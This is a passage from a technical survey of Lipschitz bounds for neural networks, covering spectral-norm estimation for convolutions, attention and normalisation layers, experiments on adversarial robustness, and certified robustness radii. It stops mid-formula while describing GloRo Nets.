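A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image and computes a weighted sum of the values under each filter at every position. This operation is linear, so it can be written as a matrix, but the matrix is very large. Singla and Feizi (2021), in *Fantastic Four*, give the example of 64 filters of 7 by 7 pixels applied to a 224 by 224 colour image. The layer has 9,408 weights, but its matrix has 802,816 rows and 150,528 columns.

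Yoshida and Miyato avoided this matrix by arranging the weights in a much smaller one, with one row for each filter, and using its spectral norm. Miyato and colleagues did the same. The small matrix computes the layer's output at a single position, so its norm can't be larger than the whole layer's, but it can be much smaller because neighbouring filter positions overlap, so each pixel affects several outputs.

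For example, if a single 3 by 3 filter has nine weights of 1/3, the reshaped matrix has a norm of √(9 × 1/9) = 1. But the filter triples the pixel values of a constant image, so the layer's true norm is 3. *Generalization bounds for deep convolutional neural networks* (2019) gives a formula for the case where all weights equal ε. With c input channels, c output channels and filters of k by k pixels, the true norm is εck², while the reshaped matrix's norm is only εck.

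Miyato and colleagues wrote that the stride (how far the filter moves at each step) and the padding at the edges would change the spectral norm only by a predefined constant. But the gap between the true norm and the reshaped matrix's norm also depends on the weights. Singla and Feizi measured a true norm of 15.92 for the first layer of ResNet-18, a standard ImageNet classifier, while their figures imply a reshaped norm of only 4.13. In the 16 layers with 3 by 3 filters, the true norm was between 1.6 and 2.7 times the reshaped one. A layer whose norm is set to 1 using the reshaped matrix may therefore still more than double the size of some changes to its input.

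Gouk and colleagues fix this by running power iteration on the convolution itself. Multiplying by W is the layer's ordinary forward pass, and multiplying by Wᵀ is its backward pass, so the program never builds the large matrix. The method accounts for padding and stride automatically. It adds little training time because only one vector passes through the layer instead of a whole batch of images.

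Singla and Feizi consider the gradient of this estimate difficult to use. Most entries of the large matrix are zeros or copies of the same few weights, but a naive calculation treats them all as independent. If u and v stay fixed, however, the estimate is u multiplied by the convolution of v, which standard software can differentiate with respect to the filter weights.

### The Fourier method

Fourier analysis gives the exact spectral norm of some convolutions. It splits an image into wave patterns of different frequencies. If the filter moves one pixel at a time and wraps around at the edges (circular padding), the convolution can change a wave's strength and phase and mix its channels, but it can't turn one frequency into another. The convolution's enormous matrix therefore separates into one small matrix for each frequency, with a row for each output channel and a column for each input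 channel.

*The Singular Values of Convolutional Layers* (Sedghi et al., 2018) finds all of a layer's singular values by taking the Fourier transform of the filters and computing the singular values of the small matrix at each frequency. The layer's spectral norm is the largest value at any frequency. For the filter with nine weights of 1/3, this is 3 and occurs at frequency zero, which corresponds to a uniform image. A filter with the two weights 1 and −1 turns a uniform image into zeros but doubles the amplitude of stripes that alternate from pixel to pixel, so its norm is 2, while the norm of its reshaped weight matrix is √2.

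The calculation is slow because an n by n image has n² frequencies. For ResNet-18 layers with 512 input and output channels, Singla and Feizi measured nearly 16 seconds on a graphics card, even though they computed only the largest singular value at each frequency. Power iteration with convolutions took about one second. Sedghi and colleagues limit the norm by clipping singular values, but only once every 100 training steps to save time. Clipping the values at each frequency separately generally produces filters as large as the image, and cutting these back to 3 by 3 changes the singular values again.

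Strides larger than one pixel complicate the method because skipping positions makes several frequencies indistinguishable. Szegedy and colleagues' 2013 formula for the norm handles this by grouping those frequencies. *Existence, Stability and Scalability of Orthogonal Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) says there is no known practical algorithm for computing all the singular values in this case, and uses power iteration to find the largest and smallest. If an upper bound is enough, one can ignore the stride, since skipping positions only removes outputs and can't increase the norm.

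### Upper bounds that are quick to compute

Singla and Feizi arrange the filter weights into four matrices. One is Miyato and colleagues' reshaped matrix, and the other three group the channels and the filter's height and width differently. They prove that, for filters of h by w pixels, √(hw) times the spectral norm of each matrix is at least the true spectral norm of the layer. The smallest of these four values is therefore also an upper bound.

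Computing the bound took about 0.03 seconds per layer. For ResNet-18's 3 by 3 layers, the bound was between 1.02 and 1.55 times the true norm, and for the 7 by 7 first layer it was 1.8 times. In a plain chain of all 17 layers, these errors would multiply to a factor of about 60. Any of the four matrices can give the tightest bound, so using all of them helps.

The bound holds for zero padding, which most networks use, even though the proof assumes circular padding. A zero-padded convolution is part of a circular one on a larger image, and the bound doesn't depend on image size. The bound's main weakness is that Singla and Feizi estimate the four norms with one round of power iteration per training step, so the result could be too low until power iteration converges.

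Gram iteration approaches the norm from above. It uses the Frobenius norm, which is never smaller than the spectral norm, and repeatedly replaces the matrix W with WᵀW. Each replacement squares the singular values, so the largest increasingly dominates the others. Taking the matching root of the Frobenius norm returns the estimate to the original scale. For the matrix with rows (3, 0) and (4, 5):

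- The Frobenius norm of W is √50, or 7.071.
- The Frobenius norm of WᵀW is 45.28, and its square root is 6.729.
- One more replacement gives a Frobenius norm of 2025.15, and its fourth root is 6.7083.

Power iteration had reached 6.7077 after three rounds, so together the two methods place the true value between 6.7077 and 6.7083. Gram iteration multiplies whole matrices, which takes more computation per round than multiplying a matrix by a vector, but it converges much faster. The matrix entries grow so quickly that a program has to rescale them as it runs.

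For a convolution, one can apply Gram iteration to the small matrix at each frequency. *On the Stability of Neural Networks in Deep Learning* (Delattre, 2025) develops the method for circular and zero padding, and covers strides and approximations based on smaller images.

### Residual connections and normalisation layers

Most modern networks have a more complex structure than a plain chain of layers. In a residual block, the output is the input plus the result of a few layers, x + φ(x). If φ has a Lipschitz constant of K, the block's constant is at most 1 + K. Even if spectral normalisation keeps K at 1, the bound doubles with every block, reaching 65,536 after 16 blocks. The block does double changes in its input if φ copies the input, but otherwise the true constant may be much lower.

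Luo and colleagues extend the rule to any network without loops. They multiply the constants along each path from the input to the output, then add the products. For two residual blocks with bounds 1 + K and 1 + M, the four paths give 1 + K + M + KM, which equals the product of the two bounds.

Replacing the sum with a weighted average stops this growth. If the block outputs 0.9x + 0.1φ(x) and φ has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, the block's Lipschitz constant is also at most 1.

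Batch normalisation can undo spectral normalisation. During training, it subtracts each channel's average over the batch, divides by the standard deviation and multiplies by a learned scale. At test time, the averages and standard deviations are fixed, so the layer is linear. *MaxGain* (2018) represents it as a diagonal matrix whose entries are the learned scales divided by the standard deviations. The matrix's spectral norm is the largest of these ratios in absolute value. A channel with a scale of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.1 multiplies changes in its input by 10.

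Dividing the preceding convolution's weights by 10 doesn't help, because the standard deviation also becomes ten times smaller and batch normalisation restores the original scale. A valid bound must include the batch normalisation layer, either as a separate factor or by combining it with the convolution before computing the norm.

Layer normalisation, common in transformers, uses the mean and standard deviation of the current input instead of fixed values from training. As Brau and colleagues explain, its slope grows without limit as the variance of the input approaches zero. In practice, software keeps the slope finite by adding a small constant to the variance, often 10⁻⁵, but with that value the slope can still reach about 316.

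### Dot-product attention

Transformers divide their input into tokens, such as pieces of text or patches of an image, and represent each as a vector. An attention layer uses three weight matrices to turn each token into a query, a key and a value. For each token, it takes the dot product of that token's query with every token's key, converts these products into positive weights that add up to 1, and outputs the weighted average of the values.

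Limiting the query, key and value weight matrices isn't enough to bound a self-attention layer, because the layer also multiplies the tokens by one another. For example, suppose the tokens are the single numbers x, t and −t, and the queries, keys and values all equal the tokens. When x is zero, all three scores are zero, and the output for x is the plain average of the tokens, which is also zero. Increasing x slightly shifts weight from −t to t, and the output's slope at x = 0 is (1 + 2t²)/3. With the same weight matrices, the slope is 67 for t = 10 and 6,667 for t = 100.

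Kim and colleagues proved in 2021 that dot-product attention has no finite Lipschitz constant on unbounded inputs. If the inputs have a limited size, there is a finite bound, but it tends to be large. Luo and colleagues' review includes one such bound, by Hu and colleagues, which grows with the square of the input's size and has a factor of n(n + 1) for n tokens. For an image divided into 196 patches, that factor is 38,612. Later work has tightened the bound.

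Kim and colleagues replaced the dot product with the negative squared distance between query and key. This makes attention Lipschitz, but the bound grows with input length. LipsFormer, a later transformer, uses a scaled cosine similarity, which ignores the lengths of the vectors. It also replaces layer normalisation and uses weighted residual connections, but it doesn't limit the weight matrices during training.

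### Transformers with enforced bounds

In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) limited the weights throughout training. They removed layer normalisation, used weighted averages for the residual connections and divided GELU's output by its maximum slope. They also divided the attention scores by the vector dimension d instead of the usual √d, which keeps the attention layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 if its inputs have a norm of 1. For larger inputs, they calculated how large the values in each layer can become and used those limits to bound the attention layer's Lipschitz constant.

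Muon, a recent alternative to the widely used AdamW optimiser, produces weight updates whose spectral norm is at most the learning rate η. If weight decay with strength λ shrinks the weights by a fraction λη at each step, it reduces a spectral norm of w by ληw, while the update adds at most η. These balance at w = 1/λ, so a weight decay of 0.1 keeps the norm at or below 10. AdamW's updates have no such limit, and both weight decay and spectral normalisation gave a worse trade-off between accuracy and Lipschitz bound with AdamW than with Muon.

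Newhouse and colleagues also developed an approximate form of clipping for use with Muon. It changes each singular value s to t = s − αs³, then changes t to t + αt³. The two steps almost cancel for small singular values but noticeably shrink large ones. They require only matrix multiplications, so all the singular values can be adjusted at once without computing them.

A small transformer trained on Shakespeare reached 60% accuracy with a Lipschitz bound below 2. A transformer with 145 million parameters trained on internet text did much worse. The table shows how often it predicted the next token correctly. The limits and bounds use root-mean-square size instead of Euclidean length, which doesn't change the norm of a square weight matrix.

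| Limit on each weight matrix | Lipschitz bound of the network | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
| 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| None (ordinary transformer) | None | 39.4% |

The network with a limit of 16 also trained on four times as much text as the ordinary one. A bound of 10²⁶⁴ is useless as a guarantee, but the network may be far less sensitive than the bound allows. On a batch of 393,000 tokens, its largest internal value was 160, compared with 148,480 in the ordinary transformer. Newhouse and colleagues take this as a sign that the network operates far from the worst case. But small internal values don't establish a small slope, so the network's true sensitivity remains unknown.

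The weight limits did help with training. The modified transformer diverged without them, while the versions with limits trained stably even without layer normalisation. Brau and colleagues likewise consider Lipschitz constraints in transformers better suited to stabilising training than to certifying robustness. They know of no transformer certified against perturbations as large as those convolutional networks can provably withstand.

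## Measured effects of spectral constraints on robustness to attacks

Limiting the norms of a network's layers might make the network harder to attack even when the resulting bound is too loose to prove robustness, but the evidence is mixed. Networks designed to keep every layer's norm near 1 have resisted attacks somewhat better than ordinary ones, and spectral normalisation has improved adversarial training. But simply shrinking the layer norms of ordinary convolutional networks has barely improved robustness, and the strongest settings reduced it.

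### Parseval networks

Szegedy and colleagues proposed penalising the layers' norms but didn't test the idea. Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, turned it into a training method. For each layer, they start from the penalty

(β/2)‖WᵀW − I‖²

where I is the identity matrix and the norm is the Frobenius norm. The penalty is smallest when all the singular values of W equal 1.

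Minimising it fully after every weight update would take too long, so they take one gradient step on it instead:

W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW

This changes each singular value s to s + β(s − s³), so values above 1 shrink and values below 1 grow. For the CIFAR datasets, β was 0.0003, so one step removes about 0.06% of a small deviation from 1, and the 391 steps in an epoch remove about a fifth of it. Meanwhile, the classification loss keeps moving the weights away from orthogonality. As Brau and colleagues point out, the layers end up close to orthogonal, but the Lipschitz bound isn't strict.

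For convolutions, Cisse and colleagues apply the penalty to the reshaped weight matrix and scale down the layer's output to allow for overlapping filter positions. They also replace the sums in residual connections with weighted averages. The final layer has only ordinary weight decay, so the whole network's Lipschitz constant can still exceed 1.

They trained wide residual networks on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN, and smaller fully connected networks on MNIST and CIFAR-10. They attacked all of them with FGSM and gave the attack's strength as a signal-to-noise ratio in decibels. The perturbation's ℓ2 length is 0.3% of the image's at 50 dB, 1% at 40 dB and 2.2% at 33 dB. For a typical CIFAR-10 image, 33 dB corresponds to an ℓ∞ budget of roughly 3/255 if they measured the ratio on the original pixels, or 1.4/255 if they measured it on normalised ones. The table shows the accuracy of the residual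 networks.

| Dataset and training | Clean | 50 dB | 40 dB | 33 dB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ordinary | 95.63% | 90.16% | 76.62% | 67.21% |
| CIFAR-10, Parseval | 96.28% | 93.03% | 81.76% | 69.10% |
| CIFAR-10, adversarial | 95.49% | 91.17% | 86.75% | 84.87% |
| CIFAR-10, both | 96.08% | 92.51% | 86.89% | 84.53% |
| CIFAR-100, ordinary | 79.70% | 65.76% | 44.62% | 34.49% |
| CIFAR-100, Parseval | 80.72% | 72.43% | 55.41% | 41.19% |
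| CIFAR-100, adversarial | 79.23% | 67.06% | 56.71% | 51.78% |
| CIFAR-100, both | 80.19% | 73.41% | 58.86% | 39.56% |
| SVHN, ordinary | 98.38% | 97.04% | 92.71% | 88.11% |
| SVHN, Parseval | 98.13% | 97.86% | 93.55% | 88.47% |

Parseval training gave higher accuracy than ordinary training at every attack strength, by up to 10.8 points, and also beat adversarial training against the weakest attack. At 33 dB on CIFAR-10, however, it added only 1.9 points, while adversarial training added 17.7. Combining the two methods was not reliably better than adversarial training alone, and at 33 dB on CIFAR-100 it was 12 points worse. Without the weighted averages, the Parseval network's accuracy at 33 dB on CIFAR-10 fell to 61.38%, below that of the ordinary network.

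These single-step attacks are weak by present standards, since an ordinary network can keep some accuracy under FGSM but lose nearly all of it under PGD. Cisse and colleagues' results suggest that Parseval training makes a network less sensitive to small changes to the image, but they don't show how well it would resist a stronger attack.

### Spectral normalisation with adversarial training

A norm limit can also be useful because adversarially trained networks overfit badly. In *Generalizable Adversarial Training via Spectral Normalization*, Farnia, Zhang and Tse (2018) trained a version of AlexNet on CIFAR-10 with a 15-step PGD attack. The network classified 99% of attacked training images correctly but only 50% of attacked test images.

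Their theoretical argument extends an existing bound on test error to attacked images. For unattacked images, and leaving out factors for depth, width and image size, the bound has the form

test error ≤ (share of training images with a margin below γ) + a term proportional to √(Φ/(γ²n))

where n is the number of training images and Φ grows with the square of the product of the layers' spectral norms. The proof considers how much random noise the weights can absorb before any score shifts by more than γ/4. A network that tolerates a lot of noise can't depend on finely tuned weights, so it has less room to memorise its training images. Smaller spectral norms increase this tolerance because they limit how far a change in one layer can grow in later layers.

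Under attack, Φ gains an extra factor because changing the weights also changes the attacker's perturbation. The perturbation's direction is unstable where the gradient is tiny, so the proof assumes a minimum gradient length near the data, which a saturated network could violate. The proof also requires smooth activations, although Farnia and colleagues got similar experimental results with ReLU.

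In practice, they divide a layer's weights only if its spectral norm exceeds a limit, which they choose using 500 validation images. With this limit, AlexNet's accuracy on attacked test images rose by:

- 0.09 with single-step training, a version of FGSM for ℓ2 attacks;
- 0.11 with PGD training;
- 0.04 with Wasserstein risk minimisation, in which the attacker has no fixed budget but pays a cost that grows with the square of the distance.

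Each figure is for the attack used in training. The ℓ2 budget for the first two was 2.44, or 5% of the images' average ℓ2 norm. That implies an average norm of 48.8, which would require almost completely white images if pixel values ranged from 0 to 1. The pixel values must therefore have been rescaled, so the budget of 2.44 is not comparable with RobustBench's budget of 0.5.

Spectral normalisation helped more than the other regularisers. With PGD training, AlexNet's validation accuracy under attack was 48% without regularisation, 52% with dropout, 54% with batch normalisation, 55% with weight decay and 60% with spectral normalisation. Spectral normalisation worked better when it used the norm of the actual convolution. With Miyato and colleagues' reshaped matrix, the norms of the two convolutional layers reached 7.72 and 7.45 despite a limit of 1.6, and validation accuracy was only 55%.

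Farnia and colleagues tested spectral normalisation on 42 combinations of dataset, architecture and training method. To two decimal places, it did not lower test accuracy in any of them. It also made AlexNet more robust without adversarial training, though less so than adversarial training did. The networks were fairly small by current standards (AlexNet's clean accuracy was 79%), and the attacks were weaker than AutoAttack. The results are good evidence that spectral normalisation reduces overfitting in this setting, but they don't show that the gains would carry over to today's most robust networks.

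### Smaller norms without better robustness

In *Large Norms of CNN Layers Do Not Hurt Adversarial Robustness*, Liang and Huang (2021) found much less benefit. They trained four convolutional architectures on CIFAR-10 with weight decay, singular value clipping or "norm decay", which penalises each layer's ℓ1 or ℓ∞ norm. AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to nearly zero at budgets of 4/255 and 8/255, so they compared the methods at 1/255. The table shows robust accuracy without regularisation and with the strongest setting of each method in their main comparison.

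| Architecture | None | Weight decay | Clipping at 0.5 | ℓ1 norm decay | ℓ∞ norm decay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-11 | 60.2% | 56.3% | 48.8% | 56.5% | 56.9% |
| ResNet-18 | 37.0% | 28.2% | 35.2% | 24.5% | 20.0% |
| SENet-18 | 35.7% | 23.5% | 30.5% | 33.6% | 28.6% |
| RegNetX-200MF | 34.8% | 23.7% | 27.7% | 29.2% | 23.2% |

All 16 regularised networks in the table did worse than their unregularised counterparts. Milder settings had no consistent effect. They raised robust accuracy in 22 of 48 cases, and none of those 22 involved a RegNet. The largest gain came from clipping ResNet-18's singular values at 1.5, which raised its robust accuracy from 37.0% to 43.2%. Regularisation often improved clean accuracy.

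Liang and Huang also measured the ℓ∞ norms of layers in networks trained with three forms of adversarial training. These norms were similar to or larger than those in ordinary networks, especially in ResNet-18 and SENet-18. Liang and Huang suggest that limiting the norms makes it harder for a network to become flat around the data while still fitting the labels.

Batch normalisation makes both results harder to interpret because it allows ResNet-18's convolutions to have smaller norms without the whole network becoming less sensitive. The experiments are good evidence against using layer norms as a measure of robustness, but they don't test a network with a small bound on its overall sensitivity.

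Liang and Huang tested one such network, which uses BCOP, a type of orthogonal convolution. Its clean accuracy was 72.2%, and its robust accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255 was 8.4%, compared with 59.5% for the best defences of the time. This was a hard test for a network designed to limit ℓ2 sensitivity, because on CIFAR-10 an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 allows an ℓ2 change of up to 1.74, more than three times RobustBench's ℓ2 budget.

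### Robust networks with large Lipschitz constants

Liang and Huang support their experiments with two theoretical results. The first is that layers can have arbitrarily large norms while the network's Lipschitz constant is zero. For example, one layer might multiply the first of two values by 1,000 and the second by zero, and the next layer might multiply the first by zero and the second by 1,000. Both norms are 1,000, but the output is always zero.

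A perfectly robust network can have an arbitrarily large Lipschitz constant. The proof assumes that images from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, so the balls of radius ε around them don't overlap. It uses a function whose value throughout each ball is the number assigned to that image's class. This function is continuous on the balls because there are gaps between the classes, so a large enough neural network can approximate it to within 0.1. Rounding the network's output to the nearest class number then gives the correct label for every allowed perturbation.

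The proof then makes the network steep in a region that contains no real images, so they are unaffected. Suppose all the balls lie where pixel values are between 0 and 1. The construction adds two boxes, one with all values between 2 and 3 and another with all values between u and 4, where u is slightly above 3. The target is −1.1 on the first box and 0.1 on the second, so the outputs differ by at least 1 even with approximation errors of 0.1. As u approaches 3, the distance between the boxes shrinks to zero and the slope between them grows without limit.

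The theorem shows that a network can be robust without a small global Lipschitz constant. It doesn't establish how often training produces such networks, and a steep slope between real images could still be harmful. The result helps explain how adversarial training can work without a small global bound, since this training only has to control the network near the data.

### Why the margin matters

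The positive and negative findings are compatible because robustness depends on the size of the margin relative to the slope, so a small Lipschitz constant is sufficient only if the margin is large enough. Brau and colleagues explain that a 1-Lipschitz network can have margins so small that its guarantees are almost worthless, while an ordinary network can have a large margin at an image and lose it over a very short distance. Training therefore has to enlarge the margin as well as limit the slope. *LiST* (2026) adds that a rigid Lipschitz constraint often restricts what a network can represent and prevents it from reaching large margins.

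In Farnia and colleagues' experiments, adversarial training pushed the network to classify perturbed images correctly, and the norm limit helped it do the same for test images. Liang and Huang's training put no comparable pressure on their regularised networks to keep a margin for all perturbations within the budget.

Newhouse and colleagues compared two fully connected CIFAR-10 networks with clean accuracies of about 45%. Their Lipschitz bounds, measured in the root-mean-square norm, were 15.2 and 7,618.8. The network with the smaller bound lost accuracy more gradually as the ℓ2 attack budget increased. Matching the clean accuracies makes the comparison fairer, but the networks used different optimisers as well as different weight limits, so the bound may not explain the whole difference.

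### Object detection

In *LipSSD*, Lébé, Prudent and colleagues (2026) extended these constraints from classification to object detection. They modified the Single Shot MultiBox Detector (SSD), which finds and labels objects in an image in one pass. They made its convolutional layers approximately orthogonal and replaced ReLU with an activation that preserves gradient lengths, but left the part that predicts the exact position of each box unconstrained. A second version, SLipSSD, rescales the layers' outputs, which improves performance on clean images but raises the Lipschitz constant.

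Mean average precision (mAP) measures how well a detector finds objects while avoiding false detections. On the Pascal VOC photographs, the ordinary detector had an mAP of 78.7 on clean images and at most 2.6 under any of six attacks with an ℓ2 budget of 3. LipSSD scored between 16.6 and 52.0 under the same attacks, but 56.6 on clean images.

Lébé and colleagues then tried adversarial training with and without the constraint, using only the first two attacks in training. The next table gives scores for a larger budget of 5, which is about 2.5/255 per pixel value if spread evenly over the image.

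| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarial training | SLipSSD, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| PGD on labels | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| PGD on box positions | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| False objects | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing objects | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Wrong labels | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

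SLipSSD alone was much less robust than the adversarially trained SSD. Combining the two methods improved the scores against all four unfamiliar attacks, by up to 15.3 points, and Lébé and colleagues conclude that the methods are complementary. But if an attacker chooses whichever attack works best, the combination scores 13.2, slightly below the 15.1 of adversarial training alone.

The trade-off was better on KITTI, a dataset of driving scenes. SLipSSD scored 80.0 on clean images and 53.8 under the strongest attack, compared with 79.8 and 20.9 for the ordinary detector. The ℓ2 budget was 1 on images of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, or only about 0.14/255 per value if spread evenly. All six attacks rely on gradients, and none is equivalent to AutoAttack, which targets classifiers.

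Lébé and colleagues control the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy by multiplying the class scores by a constant τ before computing the cross-entropy loss. With a large τ, even a small margin gives a low loss, so training mainly increases the number of correct labels. Lowering τ makes training continue to increase the margins, which improves robustness but reduces clean accuracy.

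## Turning a Lipschitz bound into a robustness certificate

A Lipschitz bound and the margin at an image together give a distance within which no attack can succeed. Calculating it takes one forward pass per image, but the distance is useful only if the bound is fairly tight and the network has learned large margins.

### The certified radius

Suppose a network's logits have a Lipschitz constant of at most L in ℓ2, and its margin at some image is M. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, proved that no perturbation shorter than

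M / (√2 · L)

can change the prediction.

A perturbation of length r moves the vector of logits by at most Lr. If the leading logit falls by a and another rises by b, the gap between them closes by a + b. These changes are two coordinates of the same movement, so a² + b² can't exceed (Lr)². The sum a + b is therefore largest when a and b both equal Lr/√2, which closes the gap by √2Lr, compared with at most Lr if only one of the two logits changed. If √2Lr is less than the margin M, the second-largest logit can't exceed the leading one, and neither can any other, because the others start no closer to it.

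With L = 1 and a margin of 0.30, the radius is 0.30/1.414 = 0.212. Research on certificates often uses an ℓ2 budget of 36/255, or 0.141, and this prediction is certified at that budget. It is not certified at 72/255, or 0.282, which would need a margin of 0.399. The prediction may still be robust at 72/255, because the logits may change more slowly than L allows.

Brau and colleagues give the rule for other norms. If inputs and logits are both measured in ℓ∞, the √2 becomes 2, because each logit can change by up to Lr. In ℓ1 it becomes 1, because the changes in the two logits add up to at most Lr.

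A separate bound for each pair of classes is often tighter. Let K be a Lipschitz bound for all the layers before the last, and let wᵢ be the last layer's weights for class i. If the network predicts class j, the difference between logits j and i changes by at most K‖wⱼ − wᵢ‖ per unit of distance. The certified radius is the smallest value, over all other classes i, of the logit difference divided by this rate. For example, suppose K = 1 and the last layer has weight vectors (5, 0) and (5, 1). The general formula divides the margin by √2 times the spectral norm, a product of about 10.05. The pairwise formula divides it by the length of (0, 1), which is 1, so it gives a radius about ten times larger.

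### Why ordinary networks get tiny certificates

The simplest bound on L is the product of the layers' spectral norms, but it can be far too high. For example, two layers with the diagonal matrices diag(10, 0.1) and diag(0.1, 10) each have a spectral norm of 10, so the product is 100. But the second layer undoes the first, so together they are the identity, whose Lipschitz constant is 1. With a margin of 0.30, using the bound of 100 instead of the true constant reduces the certified radius from 0.212 to 0.0021, about half a grey level in a single pixel. Ten such pairs in a row would also leave every input unchanged, but the product would be 10²⁰.

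Tsuzuku and colleagues measured how much this matters in a small MNIST network with ordinary training. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median distance to the adversarial examples they found was 0.97. They split the gap into three factors:

- The product bound was 39.9 times the steepest slope they could find anywhere.
- That slope was 1.13 times the steepest one they could find near each image.
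- The adversarial examples were 1.82 times further away than the local slope would imply.

The first two factors are estimates, since a search can miss the steepest point, but in this network multiplying the norms clearly caused most of the looseness in the bound.

Residual connections also loosen the bound. For a block x + φ(x) with φ(x) = −0.5x, the usual bound is 1.5 but the true constant is 0.5. *Unlocking Deterministic Robustness Certification on ImageNet* (Hu, Zou and colleagues, 2023) avoids this by making φ a single convolution and moving the activation function outside the block. The block is then linear, so power iteration can estimate its norm directly.

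### Tighter bounds and their costs

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant of a neural network is NP-hard, as Xue, Lindemann and colleagues (2022) note in *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks*, so every practical method trades accuracy for speed.

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Training Certifiably Robust Neural Networks with Efficient Local Lipschitz Bounds*, calculate a separate bound for the neighbourhood of each image. Layer by layer, their program finds the lowest and highest values each neuron could take under any allowed perturbation. If a ReLU's input stays below zero for all of these perturbations, its output is always zero and can't pass on any change. The program then deletes that neuron's row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the matrix after it. Deleting rows or columns never raises a spectral norm, so the local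 bound is never worse than the product of the full matrices' spectral norms.

If the first hidden neuron in the diagonal example stays off, the remaining parts of the two matrices have norms of 0.1 and 10, and the bound drops from 100 to 1. The bound stays at 100 if both neurons can be active. Huang and colleagues therefore also cap each ReLU at a learned maximum, above which its output is constant again, and add a loss term that favours constant outputs. Applying the local bound to an already trained CIFAR-10 network raised certified accuracy only from 51.3% to 51.8%, while training with the bound gave 54.3%.

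A local bound holds only inside the ball used to calculate it, so every image needs its own power iteration in every layer. For one layer of the CIFAR-10 network, convergence took 137 iterations on average. Much of this work is avoidable because the global bound already certified 51.0% of the test images and the network misclassified another 35.2% under PGD, which left only 13.8% that needed the local calculation.

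Semidefinite programming can tighten the global bound instead. Fazlyab, Robey and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient and Accurate Estimation of Lipschitz Constants for Deep Neural Networks*, introduced this approach as LipSDP. For any two inputs, let u be the difference in a neuron's value before the ReLU and v the difference after it. A ReLU's slope is between 0 and 1, so v lies between 0 and u, and v(u − v) is never negative. For a network with one hidden layer, LipSDP looks for the smallest L for which some non-negative weights λᵢ satisfy

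‖Δy‖² + 2 Σ λᵢvᵢ(uᵢ − vᵢ) ≤ L²‖Δx‖²

for every input change Δx and all values of v, where Δy is the change in output. The sum can't be negative, so ‖Δy‖ is at most L‖Δx‖. Finding the best weights is a semidefinite program, a kind of optimisation problem that a solver can take to its global minimum. In the diagonal example, weights of 0.01 and 100 give a bound of exactly 1.

LipSDP also has a variant with extra weights for pairs of neurons. Fazlyab and colleagues reported that its bounds almost matched a lower estimate of the true constant, but the inequality behind it fails for ReLUs. A single ReLU satisfies Δv(Δu − Δv) ≥ 0, where Δu and Δv are the changes in its input and output. The variant wrongly applies this rule to the difference between two neurons. Suppose one neuron's input rises from 0 to 1 and another's from −2 to −1. Their outputs rise by 1 and 0. The input changes differ by 0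 and the output changes differ by 1, so the product is 1 × (0 − 1), which is negative. This variant's results are therefore not guaranteed to be upper bounds, but the version with one weight per neuron doesn't have this problem.

The main drawback of LipSDP is its size, since its constraint involves one matrix that covers every neuron in the network. Xue and colleagues split this constraint into smaller ones without losing accuracy, which helps most in deep networks. However, *Improved Scalable Lipschitz Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025) describes methods of this kind as much less scalable than multiplying norms.

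LipLT is a compromise from Fazlyab, Entesari and colleagues (2023), in *Certified Robustness via Dynamic Margin Maximization and Improved Lipschitz Regularization*. It writes each ReLU as half its input plus a remainder whose slope is between −½ and ½. The halves combine into an ordinary matrix product, in which layers can cancel, and only the remainder needs the product of norms. For two layers the bound is

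½‖W₂W₁‖ + ½‖W₂‖‖W₁‖

The diagonal example gives ½ + 50 = 50.5. This only halves the product bound, but the method is fast enough to use during training.

| Method | Bound for the diagonal example | Certified radius at a margin of 0.30 |
|---|---|---|
| Product of norms | 100 | 0.0021 |
| LipLT | 50.5 | 0.0042 |
| Local bound, one neuron always off | 1 | 0.212, if the ball is that large |
| LipSDP, one weight per neuron | 1 | 0.212 |

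### Training for a large radius

A better estimate of L doesn't reduce an ordinary network's true Lipschitz constant or increase its margins. Training has to do that, most directly by including the certificate in the loss.

Lipschitz-margin training, the method of Tsuzuku and colleagues, starts from a desired radius c. Each training step works as follows:

1. Run the images through the network to get their logits.
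2. Calculate a bound L from the current weights.
3. Add √2cL to every logit except the correct one.
4. Compute the usual cross-entropy loss from the altered logits and update the weights.

After step 3, the correct class still has the highest score only if the prediction is certified at radius c. The optimiser can lower the loss by widening the margin or by reducing L, since L also depends on the weights. If c is too large, the loss is lowest when the network gives the same output for every image.

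In the small MNIST network, Lipschitz-margin training raised the median certified radius from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median distance at which attacks had broken the ordinary network. The product bound was also much tighter, at 1.42 times the steepest slope found. Tsuzuku and colleagues compared the method with weight-based regularisers on a 16-layer network for SVHN, using an attack that searches for small ℓ2 perturbations. For perturbations of size 0.5, accuracy was 55.1% with Lipschitz-margin training, 21.0% with weight decay, 20.4% with a spectral norm penalty and 17.9% with Parseval training. Its clean accuracy was about two points lower than that of the other methods. They attribute the difference in robustness to their loss, which enlarges the margins, and to their bound, which includes batch normalisation. Batch normalisation otherwise cancels the limits on the weights.

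Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, leave the existing logits alone and add an extra class, written ⊥, that means "not certified". Their networks are known as GloRo Nets. If j is the predicted class and Kᵢⱼ bounds how fast the difference between logits i and j can change, the score of the new class is the largest value of

fᵢ + εKᵢⱼ

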